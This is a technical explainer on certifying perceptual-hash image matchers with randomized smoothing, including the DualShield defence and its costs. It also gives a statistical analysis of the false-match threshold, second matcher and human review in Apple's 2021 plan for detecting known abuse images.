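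More noise gives larger radii but hides more of the picture. At σ = 0.5, the noise's standard deviation is about half the range from black to white, and a network that has seen only clean photographs will often fail on such noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their image classifiers on noisy pictures. On ImageNet, the classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67 per cent of test pictures correctly, and 49 per cent were correct and certified at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44 per cent, and 12 per cent of pictures were correct and certified at a radius of 3.

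### Why the majority cannot flip

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the original picture. Altering the picture moves the whole cloud without changing its shape. The matcher's answer at each point stays the same, so the share of matches changes only because the cloud covers different points.

In the example, we know only that the matcher rejects at most 1 per cent of the original cloud, so a proof has to allow for the most harmful arrangement of those rejections. The further a point lies in the direction of the move, the more likely it is after the move compared with before. The worst matcher therefore rejects everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. For 1 per cent of the original cloud to lie beyond it, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the original picture.

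If the attacker moves the picture a distance r towards this boundary, the share of matches falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

For a matcher with a flat decision boundary, p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, moving the input by 0.5 leaves 91 per cent of the noisy copies matching, moving it by 1 leaves 63 per cent, and moving it by 1.16 leaves half. No other matcher with the same p can lose matches faster. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a radius larger than 1.16 from p alone, because the matcher might have this flat boundary.

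### What a limited number of copies can prove

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network, so the program estimates a lower bound from a sample. The bound is highest when all n noisy copies match. In that case, if the operator accepts a probability α of overestimating p, the bound is α^(1/n). The reasoning is the same as for the 3/n rule, but the confidence level here is stricter. The table uses α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5.

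| Noisy copies, all matching | Highest provable p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Proving that p is at least 0.99 takes 688 copies with no misses. Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 increases the radius by only about 55 per cent. Even if a matcher accepted every picture, 100,000 copies could not prove a radius above 1.91.

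With α = 0.001, each run has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a radius that is too large because of a misleading sample of random noise. This is not the chance that an attack succeeds, because no attack within a valid radius can change the majority, however many the attacker tries. An operator who certifies a million pictures should allow for an average of up to 1,000 invalid radii. Lowering α to one in a billion would reduce that average to at most 0.001 and take only three times as many clean copies for the same p.

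The guarantee describes the majority over infinitely many noisy copies, but a working matcher has to decide from a limited number of them. The program by Cohen and colleagues abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12 per cent of pictures when it used 100 copies of each, and on 1 per cent when it used 10,000. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to force abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. If the operator treats an abstention as "no match", the attacker evades the matcher despite the guarantee. Sending abstentions to a human reviewer would prevent this.

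### Smoothing a distance or an embedding

A vote settles whether one pair matches at one threshold. To bound the distance itself, a program can take the median distance over the noisy copies. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) developed this method for programs that draw boxes around objects in a picture, but it works for any number that a network outputs. A change of size ε can raise the median no further than the Φ(ε/σ) percentile of the original distances. When ε equals σ, this is the 84th percentile. So if 84 per cent of the noisy copies are within nine bits of the reference, a change of size σ cannot raise the median above nine bits.

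The average would give a weaker bound, because a few extreme distances can change it a lot. For example, suppose the average distance between a 96-bit reference hash and the noisy copies' hashes is four bits. From that alone, one can prove only that the average stays below about 22 bits after a change of size σ.

Averaging works better for embeddings, because many networks scale them to length 1, which rules out extreme values. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022) proved that the average embedding of the noisy copies moves by at most √(2/π)/σ times the size of the change to the input. With σ = 0.5, the factor is about 1.6. If the average embedding is 0.35 inside the match threshold, no input change smaller than about 0.22 can move it outside the threshold.

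A search also has to return the right picture among many. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) handles this by measuring how much closer the query's embedding is to the nearest correct picture than to the nearest wrong one. When the embedding moves, its distance to each picture changes by no more than the distance it moved. A correct picture therefore stays nearest as long as the embedding moves by less than half the difference between the two original distances.

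*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extended the guarantee to outputs compared by any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the Hamming distance between hashes. Its program looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy copies' outputs and returns the ball's centre. If a ball of radius B around that centre still contains more than half of the outputs after any permitted change to the picture, then the centre returned for the altered picture is at most 2B away. This is because the altered picture's own smallest ball has a radius of at most B and contains at least half of the same outputs, so the two balls must share an output.

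Finding the exact centre can be very slow, and the researchers' general shortcut raises the bound to 3B. An operator using the shortcut would need a B of three bits to guarantee that a smoothed hash moves by at most nine bits.

### DualShield

Sun and colleagues presented DualShield in August 2026 as a way to protect existing matchers without retraining them. For each comparison, the program adds fresh noise with σ = 0.10 to both the reference picture and the query (the uploaded picture). It then hashes both and checks whether at most 20 per cent of the bits differ. The first 100 comparisons determine the majority answer, and another 5,000 provide the lower bound on p, with α = 0.001.

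DualShield also alters each reference picture before its owner publishes it. A program makes 200 small adjustments, changing no colour value by more than 16 levels, so that copies match more reliably under noise and attack without making unrelated pictures more likely to match. The platform stores this altered version as the reference, and attackers see only that version.

The researchers tested eight hash systems: NeuralHash, DINOHash, HybridHash, SSCD, SimDINO, ViT2Hash, and two networks from the CertPHash project, C-PDNA and C-PDQ. For each, they certified 300 pairs of matching pictures. The average certified radius was 0.2987 for NeuralHash and 0.2993 for the other seven.

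The figures are identical because of the settings. With σ = 0.10 and α = 0.001, the largest provable radius is 0.2993, even if all 5,000 comparisons agree. The votes were therefore almost always unanimous, so the figures cannot show which of the seven is most robust. With noise but no hardening, the average over all eight was 0.252, and NeuralHash's was 0.169.

These radii are Euclidean distances between pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, with colour values from 0 to 1. A change of 0.3, spread evenly, alters each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. In a file that stores whole levels, an attacker could change only about 5,800 of the 786,432 values, by one level each, before leaving the certified region.

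The attack tests allowed much larger changes, with Euclidean budgets of 40, 90 and 180, or about 11, 26 and 52 levels per value. Even the smallest budget is more than 130 times the certified radius, so the proof does not apply to these results. The table shows how often white-box attackers evaded the matchers.

| Attack budget | Average of eight, original | Average of eight, noise only | Average of eight, noise and hardening | NeuralHash, noise and hardening |
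|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 90 | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| 180 | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% | 60.0% |

Black-box attackers with 1,500 queries never succeeded against the full defence at the two smaller budgets. At the largest budget, 180, they evaded NeuralHash 13.3 per cent of the time and SSCD 17.7 per cent, but the altered pictures were badly distorted.

The white-box results may be optimistic. An attacker who knows about the noise would naturally average over many noisy copies when calculating each step. Sun and colleagues do this when hardening a picture, but they don't mention averaging in their description of the attack.

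Hardening is also impossible for pictures already in circulation. People who share known abuse images have the unaltered files, so a platform searching for those images would get only the protection shown in the "noise only" column.

### What DualShield costs in accuracy and image quality

DualShield made several matchers worse at recognising ordinary copies. After a crop that kept 90 per cent of each side, the protected NeuralHash missed 26.7 per cent of copies and the protected SSCD missed 79.3 per cent. After a two-degree rotation, they missed 14.2 and 69.0 per cent. Without DualShield, neither matcher missed more than 2 per cent under these edits.

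The rate of false matches hardly changed. On 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures, NeuralHash had no false matches before or after, and HybridHash's rate rose from 0.05 to 0.30 per cent. This test could detect only a large increase. The pairs came from 100 images, and even if they were independent, 2,000 pairs without an error would only put the false-match rate below 0.15 per cent.

Hardening also changes the published picture, sometimes visibly. On the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, hardened pictures averaged about 0.74 against their originals for NeuralHash, 0.63 for ViT2Hash and 0.99 for C-PDQ. Sun and colleagues describe the change as imperceptible in their method but acknowledge visible differences in texture for some matchers. They suggest weaker hardening where appearance matters, though this gives somewhat less protection.

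### Why the guarantee covers only the query

DualShield's proof treats the reference and the query as one long list of numbers and bounds the total change to that list. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the reference, which the platform stores, so the total change equals the change to the query.

If somebody could alter both pictures, the certificate would cover only changes whose combined norm is below the radius of 0.2993. A change of 0.25 to each picture has a combined norm of about 0.35, which exceeds the radius even though each change alone is below it. The certificate also applies only to the tested pair, so the platform needs a new one if it replaces the reference or hardens it again.

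The same formula can certify a "no match" answer for a particular pair, but the researchers reported radii only for matching pairs and did not test crafted collisions.

### What a smoothing certificate does not show

A smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original matcher. A matcher could wrongly reject one exact file but accept every noisy version of it. The vote on that file would be unanimous and the certified radius would be as large as possible, yet the original matcher would still reject the file. The certificates therefore don't apply if an operator computes them with noise but then runs the original matcher to save time.

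The majority can also be wrong. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. In an extreme case, C-PDQ matched every pair of unrelated pictures yet had an average certified radius of 0.2993.

### Noise compared with deterministic bounds

Deterministic bounds, such as those for CertPHash, can't fail because of an unlucky sample. They also need no noise when the matcher runs, so an operator can certify the stored pictures once and then hash each upload normally. With smoothing, every decision takes many runs of the network. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies, although a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. At a billion uploads a day, DualShield's 5,100 noisy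 copies of each query would require about five trillion network runs a day, not counting runs on the reference pictures.

Smoothing is especially weak against small changes to every colour value. CertPHash's main certificates allow changes of up to eight levels in each value of a 64 by 64 picture, and the largest such change has a Euclidean norm of about 3.5. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all gave the same result, certifying that radius at α = 0.001 would require a σ of about 0.91, nearly the whole range from black to white. For the same change to each value of a 360 by 360 picture, σ would have to exceed 5, and the noise would hide almost all of the picture.

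When deterministic verification and smoothing with random noise can both certify robustness to the same Euclidean changes, the gain from smoothing depends on the network. In the DualShield tests, a deterministic verifier proved an average radius of 0.2968 for C-PDNA, and smoothing increased it by less than 1 per cent. For C-PDQ, smoothing increased the average radius from 0.1282 to 0.2993.

The main advantage of smoothing is that the proof requires nothing of the program that produces the votes, except that it be the one the operator runs. That program can include a large transformer, the resizing step and any rounding errors, all of which make deterministic proofs harder.

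Brau and colleagues describe another option, networks whose layers limit how much any change to the input can alter the output. If the embedding can never move further than the picture does, and it lies 0.35 inside the match threshold, then no change smaller than 0.35 can break the match. One run of the network establishes this, with no random error. But a designer has to build these limits into every layer and train the network for large margins, so the method can't protect an existing matcher without changing it. The attention layers in standard transformers also have no such limit, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

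## Judging the whole system around the matcher

An operator can use a matcher that makes mistakes if the rest of the system catches them before they do harm. Apple's 2021 plan for finding known abuse images had three safeguards. An account had to collect many matches before Apple could look at any picture, a second matcher then checked those pictures, and then people reviewed them. Apple chose the number of matches so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. Apple's FAQ, quoted by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, gives the same figure "per year".

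### How Apple arrived at one in a trillion

For each photograph a user uploaded to iCloud, the device would have sent a safety voucher, an encrypted record containing a small version of the photograph. Apple's servers could have opened the vouchers of matching photographs only after the user's account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches.

Apple found three false matches in a test of 100 million photographs and none in a separate test of about 500,000 pornographic pictures. It then assumed a much higher rate, one false match per million photographs, and a photo library larger than any iCloud user's.

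Apple's assumed error rate is 33 times the measured one, or about one and a half orders of magnitude higher, rather than the two Apple describes. The assumed rate is still about 13 times the upper bound implied by three errors in 100 million, so the margin is generous for photographs like those in the test. The evidence on pornography is weaker. Finding no errors in 500,000 pictures only shows, by the 3/n rule, that the error rate is below six per million, so for these pictures it could be higher than the rate Apple assumed.

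If false matches occur independently, the number in an account closely follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ false matches, the probability of exactly k is

e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!.

At a rate of one false match per million photographs, 100,000 photographs produce an average of 0.1 false matches. The probability of getting 30 or more is about 3 in 10⁶³.

Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that one can work backwards to the library size Apple assumed. For 30 or more false matches to have a probability of one in a trillion, the average number of false matches must be about 5.8. At an error rate of one in a million, that means a library of about 5.8 million photographs. For 100,000 photographs, a threshold of eight would have been enough. With the threshold at 30, the error rate for a library of that size could rise to one in 17,000 before the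 account's risk of being wrongly flagged reached one in a trillion. A moderate mistake in the error rate therefore hardly matters, as long as the false matches are independent.

### When false matches come together

If one photograph falsely matches, every other photograph in the library with the same hash, such as a saved copy, will match too. The table shows the effect on a library of 100,000 photographs at a false match rate of one in a million. Only the clustering changes from row to row.

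| How false matches occur | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|
| One at a time | 3 in 10⁶³ |
| In groups of 5 | 1 in 11 trillion |
| In groups of 10 | 1 in 6 million |
| In groups of 30 | 1 in 300 |

In the last row, the library consists of 3,333 groups, each with a one in a million chance of matching. Few real libraries look like this, but one group of 30 is enough to make Apple's claim false. That group alone gives the account a one in a million chance of reaching the threshold, which is a million times Apple's figure. At the measured rate of three in 100 million, the chance is still 30,000 times Apple's figure.

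Near-copies often don't share a NeuralHash code, however, since even a small crop usually changes it. So if one photo falsely matched, other shots of the same scene often would not, though exact copies nearly always would. NeuralHash's weakness at recognising copies gives accounts some protection, because a better matcher would make false matches cluster more.

False matches can also concentrate in certain accounts. Suppose that every account holds 100,000 photographs, that 1 per cent of accounts have an error rate of one in 10,000, and that the others have no errors. The average rate is still one in a million. But each error-prone account has, on average, ten false matches and a chance of about one in 4 million of reaching 30, even if its errors are independent. Averaged over all accounts, the chance of reaching 30 is about one in 400 million. Such differences between accounts are plausible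 because NeuralHash has produced collisions on faces, so somebody who mostly photographs people could have a higher error rate.

### How Apple's protocol counts repeated matches

How the servers open the vouchers determines whether a group counts as 30 matches or as one. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The device encrypts the small pictures with a secret key and puts a share of that key in each voucher. The servers can read a share only if the photograph matches, and they need more shares than the threshold t to recover the key.

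A simple version with t = 1 uses a straight line. If the key is 7, the device picks a line with a height of 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x. It gives one photograph the point (1, 10) and another the point (2, 13). The servers can't learn anything about the key from one point, because lines through it can have any height at x = 0. With both points, they can draw the line and find the 7. For t = 30, the device uses a curve that takes 31 points to determine.

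The device calculates each x from the photograph's identifier. If a user's phone and tablet both send the same photograph under one identifier, their vouchers contain the same point, so the photograph counts once. Copies with different identifiers produce different points, so each copy counts. Bhowmick and colleagues give the example of someone copying one picture from a USB drive to two devices. They write that "a mechanism outside of the cryptographic protocol" deals with this, but they don't describe the mechanism.

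The cryptographic protocol alone would therefore count every photograph in a group, and the 1 in 300 figure applies to that protocol. If Apple's 30 was t, the groups would need 31 photographs, which barely changes the result. If the undescribed mechanism counts all photographs with the same hash as one match, most of this risk disappears.

Bhowmick and colleagues also require that the protocol have no false positives, and they prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the servers learn only what the protocol is designed to reveal. But their proof takes the hashes as given, so if NeuralHash gives a beach photograph the same hash as an abuse image, the protocol is working correctly when it counts a match.

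### Collections that stay below the threshold

A high threshold protects innocent users, but it also lets people keep a small number of known abuse images undetected, and more if the matcher misses some copies. Apple had shown its experimental results to Forsyth, a professor of computer vision. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, Forsyth (2021) called the miss rate moderate and judged that the system would almost certainly identify anyone who tried to store many known images.

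Suppose the matcher has a 50 per cent chance of missing each copy, independently of the others. Somebody with 40 known images would then have about a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching 30 matches. The chance rises to about 55 per cent with 60 images, and 30 matches are almost certain with 100. This supports Forsyth's judgement, but misses can also cluster. For example, only about one photograph in 1,000 keeps its NeuralHash code after mirroring, so somebody who mirrored 1,000 known images would get about one match on average.

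### Whether two matchers make the same mistakes

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple planned to compare the small pictures with the known images again, using a different perceptual hash on its servers. Reviewers would see only accounts that this second hash confirmed. Apple chose the second hash mainly to reject crafted collisions, which anyone with access to the NeuralHash network could produce.

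How much a second matcher helps depends on q, the share of the first matcher's false matches that the second also accepts. Suppose each matcher alone has a false-match rate of one in a million. If q is a tenth, the combined rate is one in 10 million, 100,000 times the product of the two separate rates.

Two hashes can produce completely different codes and still make the same mistakes. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* gives the example of a second hash that is a cryptographic hash of the first one's output, so any two pictures that share the first code also share the second. The blog's author guessed that Apple's second hash was built much like NeuralHash but used different features, and suggested that Apple publish statistics on how the two overlap.

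To measure q, a tester collects false matches from the first matcher, runs the second matcher on each, and counts how many it accepts. Apple's test produced three. Even if the second matcher rejected all three, q could still be as high as 63 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To show that q is below 1 per cent, the tester would need 299 independent false matches, and the second matcher would have to reject them all. At the measured rate, finding that many would take about 10 billion photographs. The tester can find false matches faster by loosening the first matcher's threshold or by using kinds of pictures it often gets wrong, such as blurred faces, but q may be different for those.

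Running both matchers on the same collection is a quicker check. Among 202,599 celebrity faces, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 12 false matches with NeuralHash and 32 with PhotoDNA at a threshold of 175. If the errors were independent, the chance that the two matchers shared even one false match would be about one in 50 million, so a single shared match would be very strong evidence against independence. If they shared none, the tester could conclude only that q is probably below 22 per cent, because 12 false matches is a small sample.

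Clusters also weaken the second matcher. If 30 near-copies falsely match, the second matcher will probably accept all of them or none, so it has one chance to catch the error instead of 30. In the example with groups of 30, a second matcher that accepted one such group in 1,000 would reduce the risk from 1 in 300 to 1 in 300,000.

Against an attacker, q depends on what they know. Educated Guesswork notes that the second hash has to stay secret, because otherwise an attacker might craft a picture that matches both. Apple planned to run this hash only on servers, where it is harder to steal, and could have replaced it without changing anything on users' phones.

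Requiring two matchers to agree also increases the number of missed copies. If each independently misses 10 per cent of copies, the pair misses 19 per cent.

### What human reviewers add

Apple's reviewers would have looked at the small pictures and decided whether they showed child abuse. If so, they would have disabled the account and reported the user to NCMEC. If not, they would have passed the case to engineers for analysis.

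Apple did not have the known images, so its reviewers could only judge what a picture showed, not compare it with the database entry it had matched. This would also have protected users from a faulty database. If somebody had added the hash of a political poster, the reviewers would have seen a poster and would not have reported the user. Apple also planned to use only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had supplied.

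Reviewers should easily catch most accidental errors, such as a flagged photo of a beach or a nail, and many deliberate ones. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* reports researcher Nicholas Weaver's view that people who crafted collisions could only "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images". To do even that, they would need to know hashes in the database and make more than 30 colliding pictures for one account.

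Legal pictures that resemble abuse images are harder for reviewers to judge. A reviewer who sees only a low-resolution picture of a young-looking adult may take the adult for a child, and an attacker would probably start from pictures of this kind. A reviewer also can't tell from a photograph why somebody took it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite a 2022 New York Times article about a father whom Google flagged after he photographed his naked toddler for a doctor. He had taken the photographs himself, so they were not copies of known abuse images, but a reviewer would face the same difficulty if a matcher falsely matched such a photograph.

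The number of cases also matters. At ten seconds per picture, checking a million false matches a day would take about 350 people working eight hours every day. Educated Guesswork likewise suggests that human review would probably prevent most false reports to the police, but would work less well if there was a huge amount to review.

### Errors that nobody reviews

Reviewers' decisions and users' appeals provide evidence from real use, but only about the pictures the system flags. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's report for 2024, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.12 per cent after appeals, and describe its rates for 2022 and 2023 as similarly low.

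The meaning of such a percentage depends on its denominator. Suppose a platform checks 10 billion uploads, removes a million of them, and restores 1,200 after appeals. The restored pictures are 0.12 per cent of the removals but about one in 8 million uploads. If successful appeals restore only a tenth of the wrongly removed pictures, the platform has made 12,000 wrong removals, or 1.2 per cent of all removals. Neither percentage includes the false matches that reviewers rejected before any removal.

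Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that to correct false matches, operators need many reviewers and have to store the wrongly flagged pictures until they are reviewed. Users may lose access to their accounts while they wait for a decision.

Apple's design would have hidden more errors than an ordinary review system does. Its servers could not open any of an account's vouchers until the account crossed the threshold. Devices would also have replaced some real vouchers with synthetic ones that looked like matches, so that Apple could not count the real matches in an account. This would have protected users' privacy, but it would also have kept Apple from noticing an innocent account with 25 false matches. If false matches had become more common, Apple might not have known until innocent accounts began to cross the threshold.

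Reviewing flagged accounts could have quickly refuted the one-in-a-trillion claim. With a billion accounts, the claim implies one wrongly flagged account every thousand years on average, so even one in the first year would be strong evidence against it. By the 3/n rule, confirming the claim would require three trillion account-years without an error, or 3,000 years with a billion accounts.

Reviewers don't see missed copies in any system. An operator can measure how often copies are missed by adding the hashes of harmless test pictures to the database, uploading edited copies through the ordinary service, and counting how many the system catches.

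An operator who runs two matchers side by side can also estimate how many copies both miss. Suppose the first finds 800 copies in a batch of uploads, the second finds 700, and 560 copies are found by both. The second matcher then found 70 per cent of the first one's copies. If it also found 70 per cent of all the copies, the batch contains 1,000, and both matchers missed 60. But this works only if the matchers miss copies independently. If both tend to miss mirrored pictures, the true number is higher than 60.

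### What outsiders could check

Apple offered outsiders several ways to inspect the system. The matching code was to be part of the operating system, where researchers could examine it. Apple promised to publish the threshold for each version, along with a code that identified the encrypted database, so that users could confirm they all had the same database. Auditors could check that it contained only hashes from the participating organisations.

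None of this would have let outside researchers repeat the error test. They had neither Apple's test photographs nor the unencrypted hashes, and nothing on the device showed whether a photograph matched.

In *Revisiting First Impressions* (2021), Open Privacy, a Canadian non-profit that studies privacy technology, objected that outsiders did not know what the 100 million photographs showed or how large the database was. It also called the sample small, given that WhatsApp users were sharing 4.5 billion photographs a day in 2017.

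The complaint about sample size is the weakest of these. At a true rate of one in a million, 100 million photographs would produce an average of 100 false matches, so the test was large enough to check Apple's assumption for photographs of that kind. The unknown mix of photographs is a more serious problem. A collection of unrelated pictures from many sources, for example, would contain few of the repeated shots and saved copies common in a family's library. Apple reported false matches per photograph, but a test on whole libraries would also have shown how often several occur in one account.

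Apple relied on its wide margin to allow for this uncertainty. It also planned to keep measuring the error rate after launch and to adjust the threshold, though never below the level needed to meet its one-in-a-trillion limit. Educated Guesswork considered the calculation fairly reasonable as long as nobody attacked the system. Forsyth concluded from Apple's material that the threshold made false alerts extremely rare.

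Forsyth's assessment gives outsiders an expert's opinion but no data to check it against. Forsyth also wrote that simple operations such as cropping would not change a picture's fingerprint, but McKeown and Buchanan later found that a small crop nearly always changed it. They may have tested a different version of NeuralHash. MacRumors reports that Apple said in August 2021 that the network developers had extracted was a generic version, not the final one. The cryptographer Matthew Green replied that if the extracted version had collisions, he expected the final one to have them too.

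Apple never deployed the system. It withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel date the final cancellation to December 2022. As a result, nobody can check the one-in-a-trillion figure against records of flagged accounts or reviewers' decisions, because no such records exist.
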